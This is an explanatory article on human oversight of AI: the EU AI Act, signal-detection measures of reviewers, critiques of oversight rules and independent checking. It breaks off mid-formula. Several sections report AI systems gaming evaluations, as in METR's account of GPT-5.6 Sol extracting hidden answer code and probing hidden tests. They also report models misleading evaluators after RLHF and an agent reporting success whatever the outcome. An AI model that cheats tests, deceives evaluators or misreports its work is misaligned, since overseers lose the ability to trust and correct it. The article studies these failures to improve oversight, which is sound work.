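# Human oversight of advanced AI by independent inspection

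## What is human oversight of an AI system, and when is it meaningful?

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor what the system does, judge it, and can stop or correct it. Governments and companies rely on it wherever an AI system's mistakes could injure people, cost them money or deprive them of a right. These settings include hospitals, courts, hiring and border control, and more recently offices where AI systems write documents and computer code. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for the systems it classes as high-risk. Researchers in aviation and industrial control were arguing about whether people can do this job long before the current generation of AI.

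For example, a law firm might use an AI system to draft legal memos. A client asks whether a supplier can escape liability under a contract. The system answers no in a four-page memo that cites six court decisions, and a lawyer must approve the memo before it goes out. She is the *supervisor* here, the person with the duty of oversight, whatever her job title.

She could examine three things. The first is the system's output, the memo. The second is the record of the instructions the system received, the searches it ran and the documents it retrieved to produce the memo. The third is the system itself. She, or more likely someone with better technical access, could test it, for instance by asking it questions whose answers lawyers already know and counting its mistakes. A good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the others. A memo can be right even if the system invents a decision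 in one memo out of twenty, and a tidy record of searches does not show that the system read the decisions correctly.

Suppose she reads the memo, finds it well organised, recognises two of the case names and approves it. She has made a *plausibility judgement*, which means accepting or rejecting an output by how right it looks, using only the output and what one already knows. If she instead finds the six decisions in the court's own database and reads the relevant passages, she is carrying out *independent inspection*, which means testing an output or a system with evidence, methods or instruments that the system did not supply. Rereading the memo for an hour would still be a plausibility judgement, because it would give her no evidence from outside the memo.

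Two biases can push her towards approval. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion and discount evidence against it. *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes.

Supervisors also differ in how closely they follow the decisions they oversee. In the terms of *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a person *in the loop* approves each decision, as the lawyer does; a person *on the loop* watches and steps in on exceptions; and a person *over the loop* sets objectives and reviews performance in aggregate. These positions affect what a supervisor can notice. Someone who watches an AI agent, a system that takes actions such as editing files by itself, needs a signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones. The lawyer doesn't need that signal, but because she sees one memo at a time, she will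 not spot a slow rise in errors across a thousand. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides oversight into three layers: people who correct single outputs in real time, people who watch the system's behaviour over many cases and retrain or redesign it, and people who enforce legal and contractual obligations.

### When oversight is meaningful

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors data protection in the EU's own institutions, defines meaningful and effective oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Oversight is *meaningful* when a person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions and is not just a procedural formality or a symbolic gesture. It is *effective* when it tangibly improves outcomes, above all by preventing or reducing harm.

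The lawyer's signature does nothing to meet this demanding standard. If the firm's memos would have reached clients with the same errors had she never looked, her oversight was not meaningful, however carefully she read. Testing whether oversight is meaningful therefore requires comparing decisions made with and without the supervisor. Gaube and colleagues likewise measure effectiveness by how far oversight lowers the likelihood and severity of harm, and they distinguish versions of oversight by how ambitious they are. At a minimum, the person takes over when the system fails. A harder task is to detect the system's errors and override them. The hardest is to intervene on the wrong outputs while leaving the right ones alone, well enough that person and system together do better than either would alone.

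*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns et al., 2024) takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argues that a supervisor is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

*Causal power* is the power to make a real difference to the system or its effects. The lawyer lacks it if the firm's software sends every memo whether or not she has approved it, or if nobody reads her objections. The EDPS describes a real case from 2020, when Ofqual, the English exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

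*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what they would lead to. The lawyer lacks it if she is a tax specialist who does not know the contract cases, or if the firm has cancelled its subscription to the database. She needs only enough knowledge to recognise the risk and know what to do about it.

*Self-control* means that she can choose any of the options open to her and carry it out. She lacks it if she hasn't slept and this is her sixtieth memo of the day. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders. Such a person may be useless as an overseer even with a working stop button and full information on the screen.

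*Fitting intentions* means that she wants to reduce the risk, with due regard to everyone's interests. She would fail this condition if she were malicious, but she might also fail it if the firm paid her by the number of memos she releases, or made her responsible both for checking the memos and for meeting the client's deadline. The work itself can also weaken good intentions. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds an answer. Many still tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

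According to Sterz and colleagues, the conditions for being morally responsible for something are causal power, epistemic access and self-control. So an effective supervisor is a morally responsible one who also means well. If a firm denies the lawyer access to the case law, it cannot fairly blame her for the invented citation she let through, because the firm removed a condition of her responsibility.

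I do not think an organisation could simply apply these conditions as a test. Their proposers do not think so either, and they leave open how much power or knowledge is enough in a given setting. Epistemic access is an especially broad condition.

A lawyer with sufficient knowledge of her situation can already recognise the invented citation. The definition does not cover how she gets that knowledge, or whether she could get it by reading the memo.

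### Oversight and control

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes oversight from control, two terms that regulators often use interchangeably. It describes *control* as operational measures, applied before or while the system runs, that are meant to prevent failures. *Oversight* either takes place after the event or is part of policy and governance, and is meant to detect failures, remedy them, or give people reasons to prevent the next one. For example, a program that blocks any memo citing a decision absent from the court's database is control, while a monthly review of memos that clients have already received is oversight.

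Whether the lawyer who approves each memo is exercising oversight or control depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If the system is only the drafting software, she is outside it, and her work of inspecting the finished memos and sending back the bad ones is oversight. If the system is the firm's whole process for producing memos, she is a part of it that stops failures from getting out, which is control. Manheim and Homewood make the same point about a quality inspector on a manufacturing line. They say that the choice is up to management, but that it is more than a matter of words because it affects how an organisation documents and runs the arrangement.

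The AI Act and most of the research use "oversight" to cover both control and what Manheim and Homewood call oversight. The EDPS regards real-time oversight, when a person can still step in before an output takes effect, as the most consequential kind, and much of that is control under Manheim and Homewood's scheme. The distinction is still useful for two reasons. Oversight that aims to prevent harm needs control, because detecting a failure prevents nothing unless someone can act on it. And a person in the loop does not necessarily exercise control. If the person's job is to approve a decision that the software has in effect already made, Manheim and Homewood see only a veneer of oversight on an automated process.

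### Monitoring as signal detection

How good is a supervisor at telling wrong outputs from right ones? Psychologists have a standard tool for such questions, *signal detection theory*, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for errors in AI outputs. The signal is an error. If the memo contains one and the lawyer objects, she scores a *hit*; if she approves it, that is a *miss*. If the memo is sound and she objects, she raises a *false alarm*. A miss is the same thing as a *false acceptance*, the approval of a wrong output. (Many papers treat acceptance as the positive answer and so call the frequency of false acceptances the false positive rate, which swaps the labels around.)

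Two separate quantities lie behind these outcomes. *Sensitivity* is how well the supervisor can tell wrong outputs from right ones. The *threshold*, which Langer and colleagues call response bias, is how much evidence of an error she needs before she objects. Let *H* be the share of wrong memos to which she objects, and *F* the share of sound memos to which she objects. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formulas:

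- sensitivity: *d′* = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)
- threshold: *c* = −½ [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)]

Z converts a proportion into a distance on the bell curve, in standard deviations. If a supervisor's *d′* is zero, she objects to wrong and sound memos equally often, so her objections give no information about which memos are wrong. A lower *c* means she needs less evidence to object.

This example has 1,000 memos, 50 with a serious error, and three supervisors. The figures are invented, but the formulas determine how they relate to one another.

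| Supervisor | *d′* | *c* | Errors caught (of 50) | Errors missed | Sound memos rejected (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 0 | 35 | 15 | 293 |
| Stricter | 1 | −0.5 | 42 | 8 | 475 |
| More discerning | 2 | 0 | 42 | 8 | 151 |

The stricter supervisor and the more discerning one catch the same number of errors, so a firm that counted only errors caught would rate them equally. But the more discerning supervisor rejects about a third as many sound memos. The stricter supervisor is no better than the baseline supervisor at telling flawed memos from sound ones. She catches seven more errors because she rejects more memos overall, including 182 more sound ones, just as anyone could catch all 50 errors by rejecting every memo.

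Strictness can still be the right policy. If one invented citation could lose the client a lawsuit, 182 needless second looks may be worthwhile. But strictness doesn't help the supervisor tell wrong memos from right ones. For that, she needs better evidence or a better grasp of it. According to Gaube and colleagues, successful monitoring requires that the relevant cues be available and that the supervisor notice them and interpret them correctly. If nothing on the page distinguishes an invented decision from a real one, no threshold will help her tell them apart.

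An experiment by Benk and Miller shows that the two quantities can change separately. They had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, and others saw suggestions from GPT-4, a language model. Of the suggestions selected for the experiment, 70% were right. People who saw suggestions declared a theme present on less evidence than people who worked alone. Neither sensitivity nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups, so comparing accuracy alone would have missed this difference. The result is limited evidence about oversight, because a hit meant spotting a theme, not catching an AI system's mistake, and the participants were members of the public solving word puzzles. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, but their experts were participants who knew more about the task.

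Signal detection also requires a fact about whether an output is wrong. It is easy to check whether a court decision exists, but an unfair output counts as an error only relative to some standard of fairness, and Langer and colleagues point out that somebody has to choose that standard.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product that EU safety law already regulates, or a safety component of one, or because it serves a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as education, asylum or criminal proceedings. The European Commission estimated that 5 to 15% of AI systems on the EU market would qualify. The lawyer's drafting tool would probably not qualify, since the list covers AI that helps courts interpret the law but not AI that helps law firms.

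Providers, the companies that develop such systems, must build them so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
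- intervene or bring the system to a safe halt, for instance with a stop button.

Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, have their own duty under Article 26(2) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Most of this list fits the four conditions. Sterz and colleagues match the powers to override and halt with causal power and self-control, and the duties about understanding and interpretation with epistemic access. Little in the text corresponds directly to the remaining condition, fitting intentions. They also note that the list mentions the system's output but not its input, which a supervisor may need to understand just as much. One can add that none of the five items mentions checking an output against evidence from outside the system, so a provider could satisfy the wording with a supervisor who understands the system well but judges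 every output by its plausibility.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act's clause on automation bias is the first provision of EU law to explicitly name a cognitive bias. The Act names no others. They doubt that the clause will do much. It makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, but the bias arises where the deployer uses the system, and it results from workload, motivation and organisation as well as design. The clause is also hard to enforce, because proving that a supervisor over-relied on a system requires knowing what the right decision would have been, and often nobody knows. Finally, the Act requires only awareness of the bias, and a supervisor who is aware of it may still fail to resist it.

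Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by camera. No deployer may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. There is a wide exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law may waive the requirement if it considers it disproportionate. How much the second check adds depends on how independent it is of the first.

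None of these duties applies yet. An amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on July 27, 2026. The high-risk rules will now apply from December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

### Green's objection and the replies to it

Ben Green, the best-known critic of such rules, collected 41 policy documents from around the world for *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), 23 of them proposed or enacted legislation. Some restrict decisions made by a machine alone, while others require human discretion or "meaningful" human input. All assume that people can do what the policy expects of them. Green argues that the great majority of the research suggests people cannot do this.

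His examples include people who trust algorithms too much and people who override them too often. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct at three times the true rate. American judges often override algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant before trial. These overrides widen racial disparities and typically make decisions worse. In signal detection terms, both groups had a sensitivity problem as well as a badly placed threshold: the police objected too rarely and the judges too often, and neither was good at identifying which recommendations deserved an objection. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical, or counting how often they disagree with the machine, would not improve that ability.

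Green's second charge is that the rules do harm, because they lend respectability to algorithms that should not be in use and shift the blame from the officials who bought the system to the clerk who operates it. He discusses *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores the risk of reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to use a score that may only accompany decisions judges would have reached anyway, since a score can improve decisions only by influencing them.

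Green proposes *institutional oversight*, which would still allow human oversight of algorithms. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show in writing that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the form of human oversight it proposes. The public would then have to review and approve this justification.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, and that critics should say clearly what would make oversight effective before dismissing it. In some studies, operators caught automated systems' errors. Green himself cites one, of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many erroneous scores. These findings count against the view that oversight never works, but they do not answer Green's main complaint, which is about the burden of proof: legislators wrote the rules without evidence that reviewers could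 carry them out, and a few successes elsewhere do not show that the next reviewer will succeed.

Others accept the complaint. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the draft AI Act, wanted human monitors only where someone had proven that they were effective for the case at hand. He overstated his case when he claimed that the Act gave no consideration to human error, since the Commission's draft of April 2021 already contained the clause on automation bias, as Laux and Ruschemeier record. The harder problem is that Green's proposal needs experiments with real supervisors in each setting. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, write that such experiments take a great deal of time and money, while checklists are simple but may be ineffective.

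Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, extends the objection to which answers reach the reviewer. She had eight configurations of the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers by topic. Their accuracy was nearly the same, between 68.2% and 70.3%. But when she applied one rule for referring doubtful answers to a person, the share referred ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. The experiment shows that a technical setting can determine how many answers a human reviewer sees, but no reviewers took part, so it does not show how well people would have handled the referrals.

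Green's evidence is also limited because much of it concerns risk scores, which are predictions. A judge who doubts that a defendant will reoffend has only the score, the file and her own experience to rely on, whereas the lawyer with the memo can look up the six decisions. Studies of such predictions are therefore strong evidence about how people judge plausibility, but much weaker evidence about what a supervisor can do when she has a database to check.

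## Why is it not enough that an output looks right?

A lawyer who approves a memo because it looks right will often be correct, since experienced readers notice many errors. But developers train AI systems on people's approval, and firms use approval to choose between systems. Both practices select against errors that reviewers notice, so the errors that remain are more likely to be ones she would miss.

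### How selection for approval works

Suppose the drafting system sometimes gets the client's name wrong, which the lawyer always notices, and sometimes invents a court decision, which she never notices from reading the memo. Suppose also that after each batch, the developer trains the system on her verdicts, making it more likely to write memos like the ones she approved and less likely to write memos like the ones she rejected.

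The reviewer rejects every memo with a wrong name, so the training makes such memos rarer until they almost disappear. But she approves memos with invented decisions as readily as sound ones, so invented decisions stay as common as before and make up a growing share of the remaining errors.

Training on the lawyer's verdicts may even make invented decisions more common. When no decision supports the client's position, she might send back a memo that correctly reports this and ask for more work. If the memo instead cites an invented decision, she approves it. Training then rewards the error more than the correct output.

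This process can happen without training, and without any intention to deceive by the developer or the system. If a firm tries ten drafting tools and buys the one whose memos its lawyers approve most often, it selects partly for accuracy and partly for errors its lawyers can't see. This is an example of Goodhart's law: a measure becomes less accurate once someone optimises for it.

In a well-known case from 2017, researchers used human feedback to teach a simulated robot to grasp a ball. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes how the robot placed its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Even careful evaluators could be fooled, because a hand in front of the ball and a hand around it looked much the same from the camera's position. A second camera would have exposed the difference. DeepMind (2020) cited the case as an example of an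 agent that learned to fool its human evaluator. OpenAI concluded that its method could perform only as well as the evaluator's intuition about which behaviours look correct.

### What an approval rate can hide

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong. If she approves 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, she approves 720 right outputs and 60 wrong ones. Her approval rate is 78%, and 7.7% of the approved work is wrong.

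Now suppose the system changes so that its errors are harder to see, and 60% of the wrong outputs pass. She approves 120 wrong outputs along with the same 720 right ones. The approval rate has risen to 84%, which looks like progress, but the system makes the same number of errors as before, and 14.3% of the approved work is now wrong.

A real improvement could have produced the same 84%. If the system made only 100 errors and the reviewer still let 30% of them through, she would approve 810 right outputs and 30 wrong ones.

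| | Wrong outputs (of 1,000) | Wrong outputs that pass | Approval rate | Approved work that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 30% | 78% | 7.7% |
| Errors harder to see | 200 | 60% | 84% | 14.3% |
| Fewer errors | 100 | 30% | 84% | 3.6% |

In general, let *w* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *r* the share of right outputs that the reviewer approves, and *m* her rate of false acceptance. Then:

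- approval rate: *A* = (1 − *w*)*r* + *wm*
- share of approved work that is wrong: *wm* / *A*

The firm observes only one number, *A*, so it cannot tell whether *w* has fallen, which it wants, or *m* has risen, which it fears. To distinguish the two, somebody needs *reference information*, meaning knowledge of the right answer, or of what would count as one, that does not come from the system.

In the example, the reviewer's sensitivity, measured as *d′* in signal detection theory, drops from about 1.8 to 1.0 when the errors become harder to see, although she is just as attentive and skilled as before. A firm that measured last year how well its lawyers catch errors therefore can't assume that the figure still holds after the developer updates the system.

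### An experiment with human evaluators

Those figures are invented. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for the effect in real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common final stage of language model training. Developers collect people's ratings of outputs, train a second model (the *reward model*) to predict those ratings, and adjust the language model to score well with it. The developers want correct outputs, but the training directly raises only the reward model's score. If the reward model has absorbed human weaknesses, such as a liking for confident argument, a language model that exploits the reward model may exploit people too.

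The researchers used two tasks. In one, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), too many to read properly in that time. In the other task, a model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct. They could write test cases and run the program on them. In both tasks, evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts.

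Both tasks had reference information. Earlier readers with no time limit had determined the answers to the questions about the passages, and the programming problems had an average of 34 tests each.

For the passage task, the researchers trained two versions of the model. One used a reward model based on people's judgements of arguments in this same task, and the other used general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. They had too few human ratings for programming, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, because evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The programming result therefore comes from training on an imitation of human checking. This imitation correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, fairly close to the 0.63 correlation among the evaluators themselves.

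| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False acceptance, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings while correctness barely improved. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. Wen and colleagues calculated false acceptance only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the model's accuracy cannot explain the increase.

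On the programming task, the evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting. The programming result is the weakest statistically, because it depends on ten people and only just reaches the usual significance threshold (*p* = 0.049).

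The evaluators' comments help explain why they accepted wrong outputs. Before training, the model often argued for a wrong answer incoherently, sometimes starting with one option and finishing with the other. After training, it argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. Its programs also became more tangled, so evaluators relied less on reading the code and more on their own tests. One of its faulty programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's faulty program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

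An evaluator who runs a program on her own test cases is inspecting it independently. Such tests helped less than one might hope, because training had rewarded programs for passing similar ones. An outside check can still lose its value if the developer trains the system against a close copy of it.

In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded the model for being correct instead. Correctness rose, and false acceptance increased much less.

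### The challenge to the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to build on this work. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that when they reran the code for the passage task, their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of answers. They traced this to two faults in the training.

First, the reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but never the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. Second, the language model received only the opening of each passage during training. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether these shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it judged that roughly 86% to 88% of them did not. Without that information, the model could not learn to answer correctly and could only guess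 and make the guess persuasive.

They then corrected one of the three settings, passages with the general reward. They gave both models the full text, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team defended its design by arguing that the flaws in the reward models are intrinsic to the experiment, because real evaluators also work with limited information. A person with little time, for example, can't check every answer against a long source. The team also argued that developers with less computing power than the leading laboratories still cut long texts short, and that it had never instructed or rewarded a model to deceive people.

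This reply has some merit, since many reviewers do judge without the source, like the lawyer who approves a memo from her desk. But the paper presented its method as standard and did not mention that the reward models lacked the passages. A developer who wanted correct answers would be unlikely to withhold the text that contains them.

The critique also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human evaluators, and they changed the model and prompts while fixing the faults. When they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the texts again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. This result is hard to reconcile with their statement that the missing text entirely explains the original effect. For the programming task, they found that the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not retrain the model.

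The paper's main claim, that ordinary RLHF makes models better at misleading people, has lost most of its support for the passage task and still needs a proper replication for programming. The measurements of the evaluators are still valid. Whatever made the wrong outputs persuasive, people with time limits, relevant skills and a financial incentive approved far more of them, and in the programming task they did so while trying slightly harder. Chandna and colleagues call the general mechanism clearly true in theory and say it has happened in commercial products whose developers optimised for user feedback. Neither paper shows how strong it is in a well-run training process with paid evaluators.

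The dispute also provides some evidence that neither team set out to find. A reward model without the passage can judge only whether an answer is plausible, and training against it produced persuasive guessing. Training with the passage available produced a more accurate model. The language model received the full text at the same time as the reward model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward model's access, but the result is consistent with Wen's result with rewards for correctness.

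### Success by a forbidden route

A wrong output may look right. An output that passes every test can also give a false impression of the system, because passing the tests doesn't show how the system produced it.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives models software tasks and estimates a *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In another, it made intermediate submissions containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

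METR normally scores cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the cheating attempts as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes as nearly seven working weeks. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

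The three calculations use the same model behaviour and differ only in how they treat cheating. Someone who saw only the list of passed tests would have arrived at the highest figure. METR considers none of the three figures robust, partly because excluding the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which were already scarce. Only five of the 228 tasks in the suite take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before*. METR concluded from other evidence, including further benchmark scores from OpenAI, that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

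Even the lowest estimate assumes that METR caught all the cheating. Any case it missed was counted as a success, which raised the estimate.

METR found some reassurance in how openly Sol misbehaved, since it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. It would worry more if future models showed far fewer signs of misconduct, because they might have learned to evade detection. If a developer keeps retraining a model until its monitors find nothing, the misconduct could have stopped or become invisible to them. METR says that a traditional test before release cannot determine which happened, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

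A system's own report of success is no better evidence. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that wrote code to carry out tasks in a company's business software. Faulty code produced an error message at once, but a poor business decision usually produced none. The agent nearly always reported success, whether its solution was good, mediocre or wrong. In one case it decided, with no basis in the company's data, that damaged LED boards belonged in the fridge, and wrote working code based on that decision. Only a separate program that checked the outcome exposed such mistakes.

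*FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents add features to software in stages, compares the tests that agents write with tests hidden from them. An agent typically stopped once its own tests passed, but passing them barely predicted whether it would pass the hidden ones. A hidden failure does not always mean that the agent misunderstood the feature, because in 18.1% of the failed stages the hidden tests did not compile, often because the agent had used the wrong name or format for something. When the agents noticed an earlier mistake, they often fixed it, doing so in 34 of 50 stages.

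Scientific papers raise the same difficulty. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), covers systems that design experiments, run them and write up the results. A polished manuscript from such a system may depend on a weak comparison, an invented citation, or one lucky result from many unreported attempts. Of the 24 working systems in the survey, 83% had public code, but only 38% had the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

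### Seeing the failure but not its cause

A reviewer can judge every output accurately and still fail to correct the system. In *The Observability Gap*, Wang and Wang (2026) had a coding agent build 3D scenes in Blender, a graphics program. A scene succeeded if it contained a house, two or three trees and one or two cars, all plausibly sized, on the ground and not overlapping. A human evaluator saw only the finished picture, not the code, and told the agent what was wrong.

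Three groups of ten runs received instructions at different levels of detail, from broad goals to specific algorithms. All thirty runs failed because of a problem with collisions between objects.

The clearest example comes from the group with the most detailed instructions. The agent's code checked every new object for collisions with everything in the scene, including the ground. Since every tree and car touches the ground, the program rejected every position until it ran out of time, and the picture showed only a house. The evaluator reported that objects were missing. The agent rewrote the placement code, and the trees and cars appeared, but they overlapped the house because the new code left it out of the collision check. When the evaluator reported the overlap, the agent put everything back into the check, including the ground, and the trees and cars disappeared again.

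Both comments were correct, but they didn't help because several faults in the code could produce the same picture, and the evaluator could see only the picture. In a fourth group, Wang and Wang added a single instruction about the code, which was to exclude the ground from the collision check. The agent then reached a successful scene within three feedback cycles in each of three tests.

The study is small, with one evaluator, one task and one family of models. The comparison also favours the fourth group a little, because the researchers stopped the other groups after two cycles. The hint supplied the solution, so the result shows that knowledge of the code was enough to end the deadlock, but not that an ordinary supervisor could have found the fault by looking. Wang and Wang suggest showing evaluators something between the picture and the full code, such as how often the program rejected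 a position or ran out of time. In this case, the evaluator would have learned much more from a report that the program ran out of time than from a picture of an empty lawn.

### When appearance is enough

For some tasks, an output that looks right is right. If a client wants a friendlier letter or a poster in warmer colours, her reaction determines whether the system has succeeded, because there is no hidden fact she could miss.

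For other tasks there is such a fact, but people can see it easily. DeepMind points out that it is often easier to judge whether a system has achieved an outcome than to specify the outcome in advance, which is why developers turned to human feedback. OpenAI found that training on feedback sometimes worked better than training on the score built into a task, because the evaluator shaped the goal better than the person who had written the score. Wang and Wang add that comments on the output may be enough to correct a visible fault that has one direct cause. A reviewer can correct a misspelled name without knowing how the system produced it. And when an independent check takes almost no effort, as when a program can look up a citation, there is little reason to rely on appearance.

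Judging outputs by appearance can also be enough when errors do little harm. A firm might accept that its lawyers miss 30% of the faulty memos if the memos are only for internal use. But to know this rate, it has to check a sample of approved and rejected memos against the court's database. It has to repeat this check whenever the developer retrains the system on the lawyers' approvals, because the new version may make errors that the lawyers are less likely to notice.

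## What makes a check independent?

A second lawyer who rereads a memo is a different person from the first, but he may well miss the same invented decision. A check can be independent in four ways:

- *Information*: the check uses a source other than the output and the system behind it, such as the court's database.
- *Method*: the check reaches the result by another route. If the memo calculates interest on a debt, the lawyer works it out herself from the dates and the rate instead of rereading the memo's calculation.
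- *Error*: the check tends to fail on different cases from those where the system, or another check, fails.
- *Interest*: the checker gains nothing if the work passes, unlike a lawyer whom the firm pays by the memo.

Independence of error matters most, because it determines how many faults go undetected. Its opposite is *dependence*, the degree to which one check tends to fail where another check, or the system itself, has failed. Separate information, methods and interests help reduce dependence, but none guarantees that it will be low.

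### A second transcript

A Canadian case from August 2026, *Arbuckle v. Tanner*, shows what separate information can add. A Nova Scotia father who represented himself appealed an order on parenting time and child support. The rules required a trial transcript from a certified court reporter. He certified that he had ordered one from a transcription company, but later admitted that he had prepared his materials with several AI tools (Mach, 2026, *Nova Scotia court tosses out self-represented litigant’s appeal after he blames AI*). The mother's lawyer noticed that his first version was incomplete, and the court let him file another.

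The second version carried a court reporter's certification. The mother's lawyer had ordered her own transcript from a different provider and found 39 discrepancies between the two. The law firm Gardiner Roberts' *Litigant’s Misuse Of AI Significantly Contributes To Dismissal Of His Unperfected Appeal* (2026) quotes her letter to the court. The father's version contained testimony the witness had never given, and it left out entire exchanges between the lawyers and the judge. The mother's lawyer then called the reporter, who said she had neither transcribed nor certified it. The father claimed that the AI had copied the certification from a genuine transcript on his computer without his knowledge.

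The Nova Scotia Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal. Justice Robin Gogan called his conduct "non-compliance well disguised as compliance". She added that without diligent counsel, the appeal could have gone ahead on an inaccurate record. *AI-Assisted Court Materials and Self-Reps*, published by LIANS, which insures the province's lawyers, reproduces that passage.

Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says ‘human review', send it back*, points out that nobody found the problem by examining the same document more closely. This is true of the second transcript, though an attentive reader could see that the first was incomplete. The disagreement between the transcripts showed only that at least one of them was wrong, and the reporter's denial made clear which one to distrust.

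The lawyer's interest also helped, because she worked for the mother and gained from finding faults in the transcript. An opponent is biased towards objecting too often, but this lawyer gave the court specific discrepancies that it could examine for itself.

In an American criminal case, a judge used a recording as the outside source to check an AI-generated transcript of an interview with a suspect. The transcript, which the prosecution supplied, quoted the suspect as saying, "But I need to have an attorney here." eDiscovery Today's *AI-Generated Transcript Mistake Doesn’t Impact Court Ruling* (2026) recounts that the judge listened to the audio and heard a question, "Do I need to have an attorney here?" The difference mattered because a request for a lawyer requires police to end an interrogation only if it is unambiguous. Both sentences are plausible, so rereading the transcript would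 not have exposed the mistake.

### How much a second check adds

Suppose two lawyers read each memo and each misses 20% of the errors. The share of errors that both miss is 4% (20% of 20%) only if one lawyer's misses give no information about the other's.

Let *p* be the probability that each check misses an error, and *r* the correlation between their misses. If *r* is 0, the misses are unrelated, and if *r* is 1, both checks always miss the same errors. Then:

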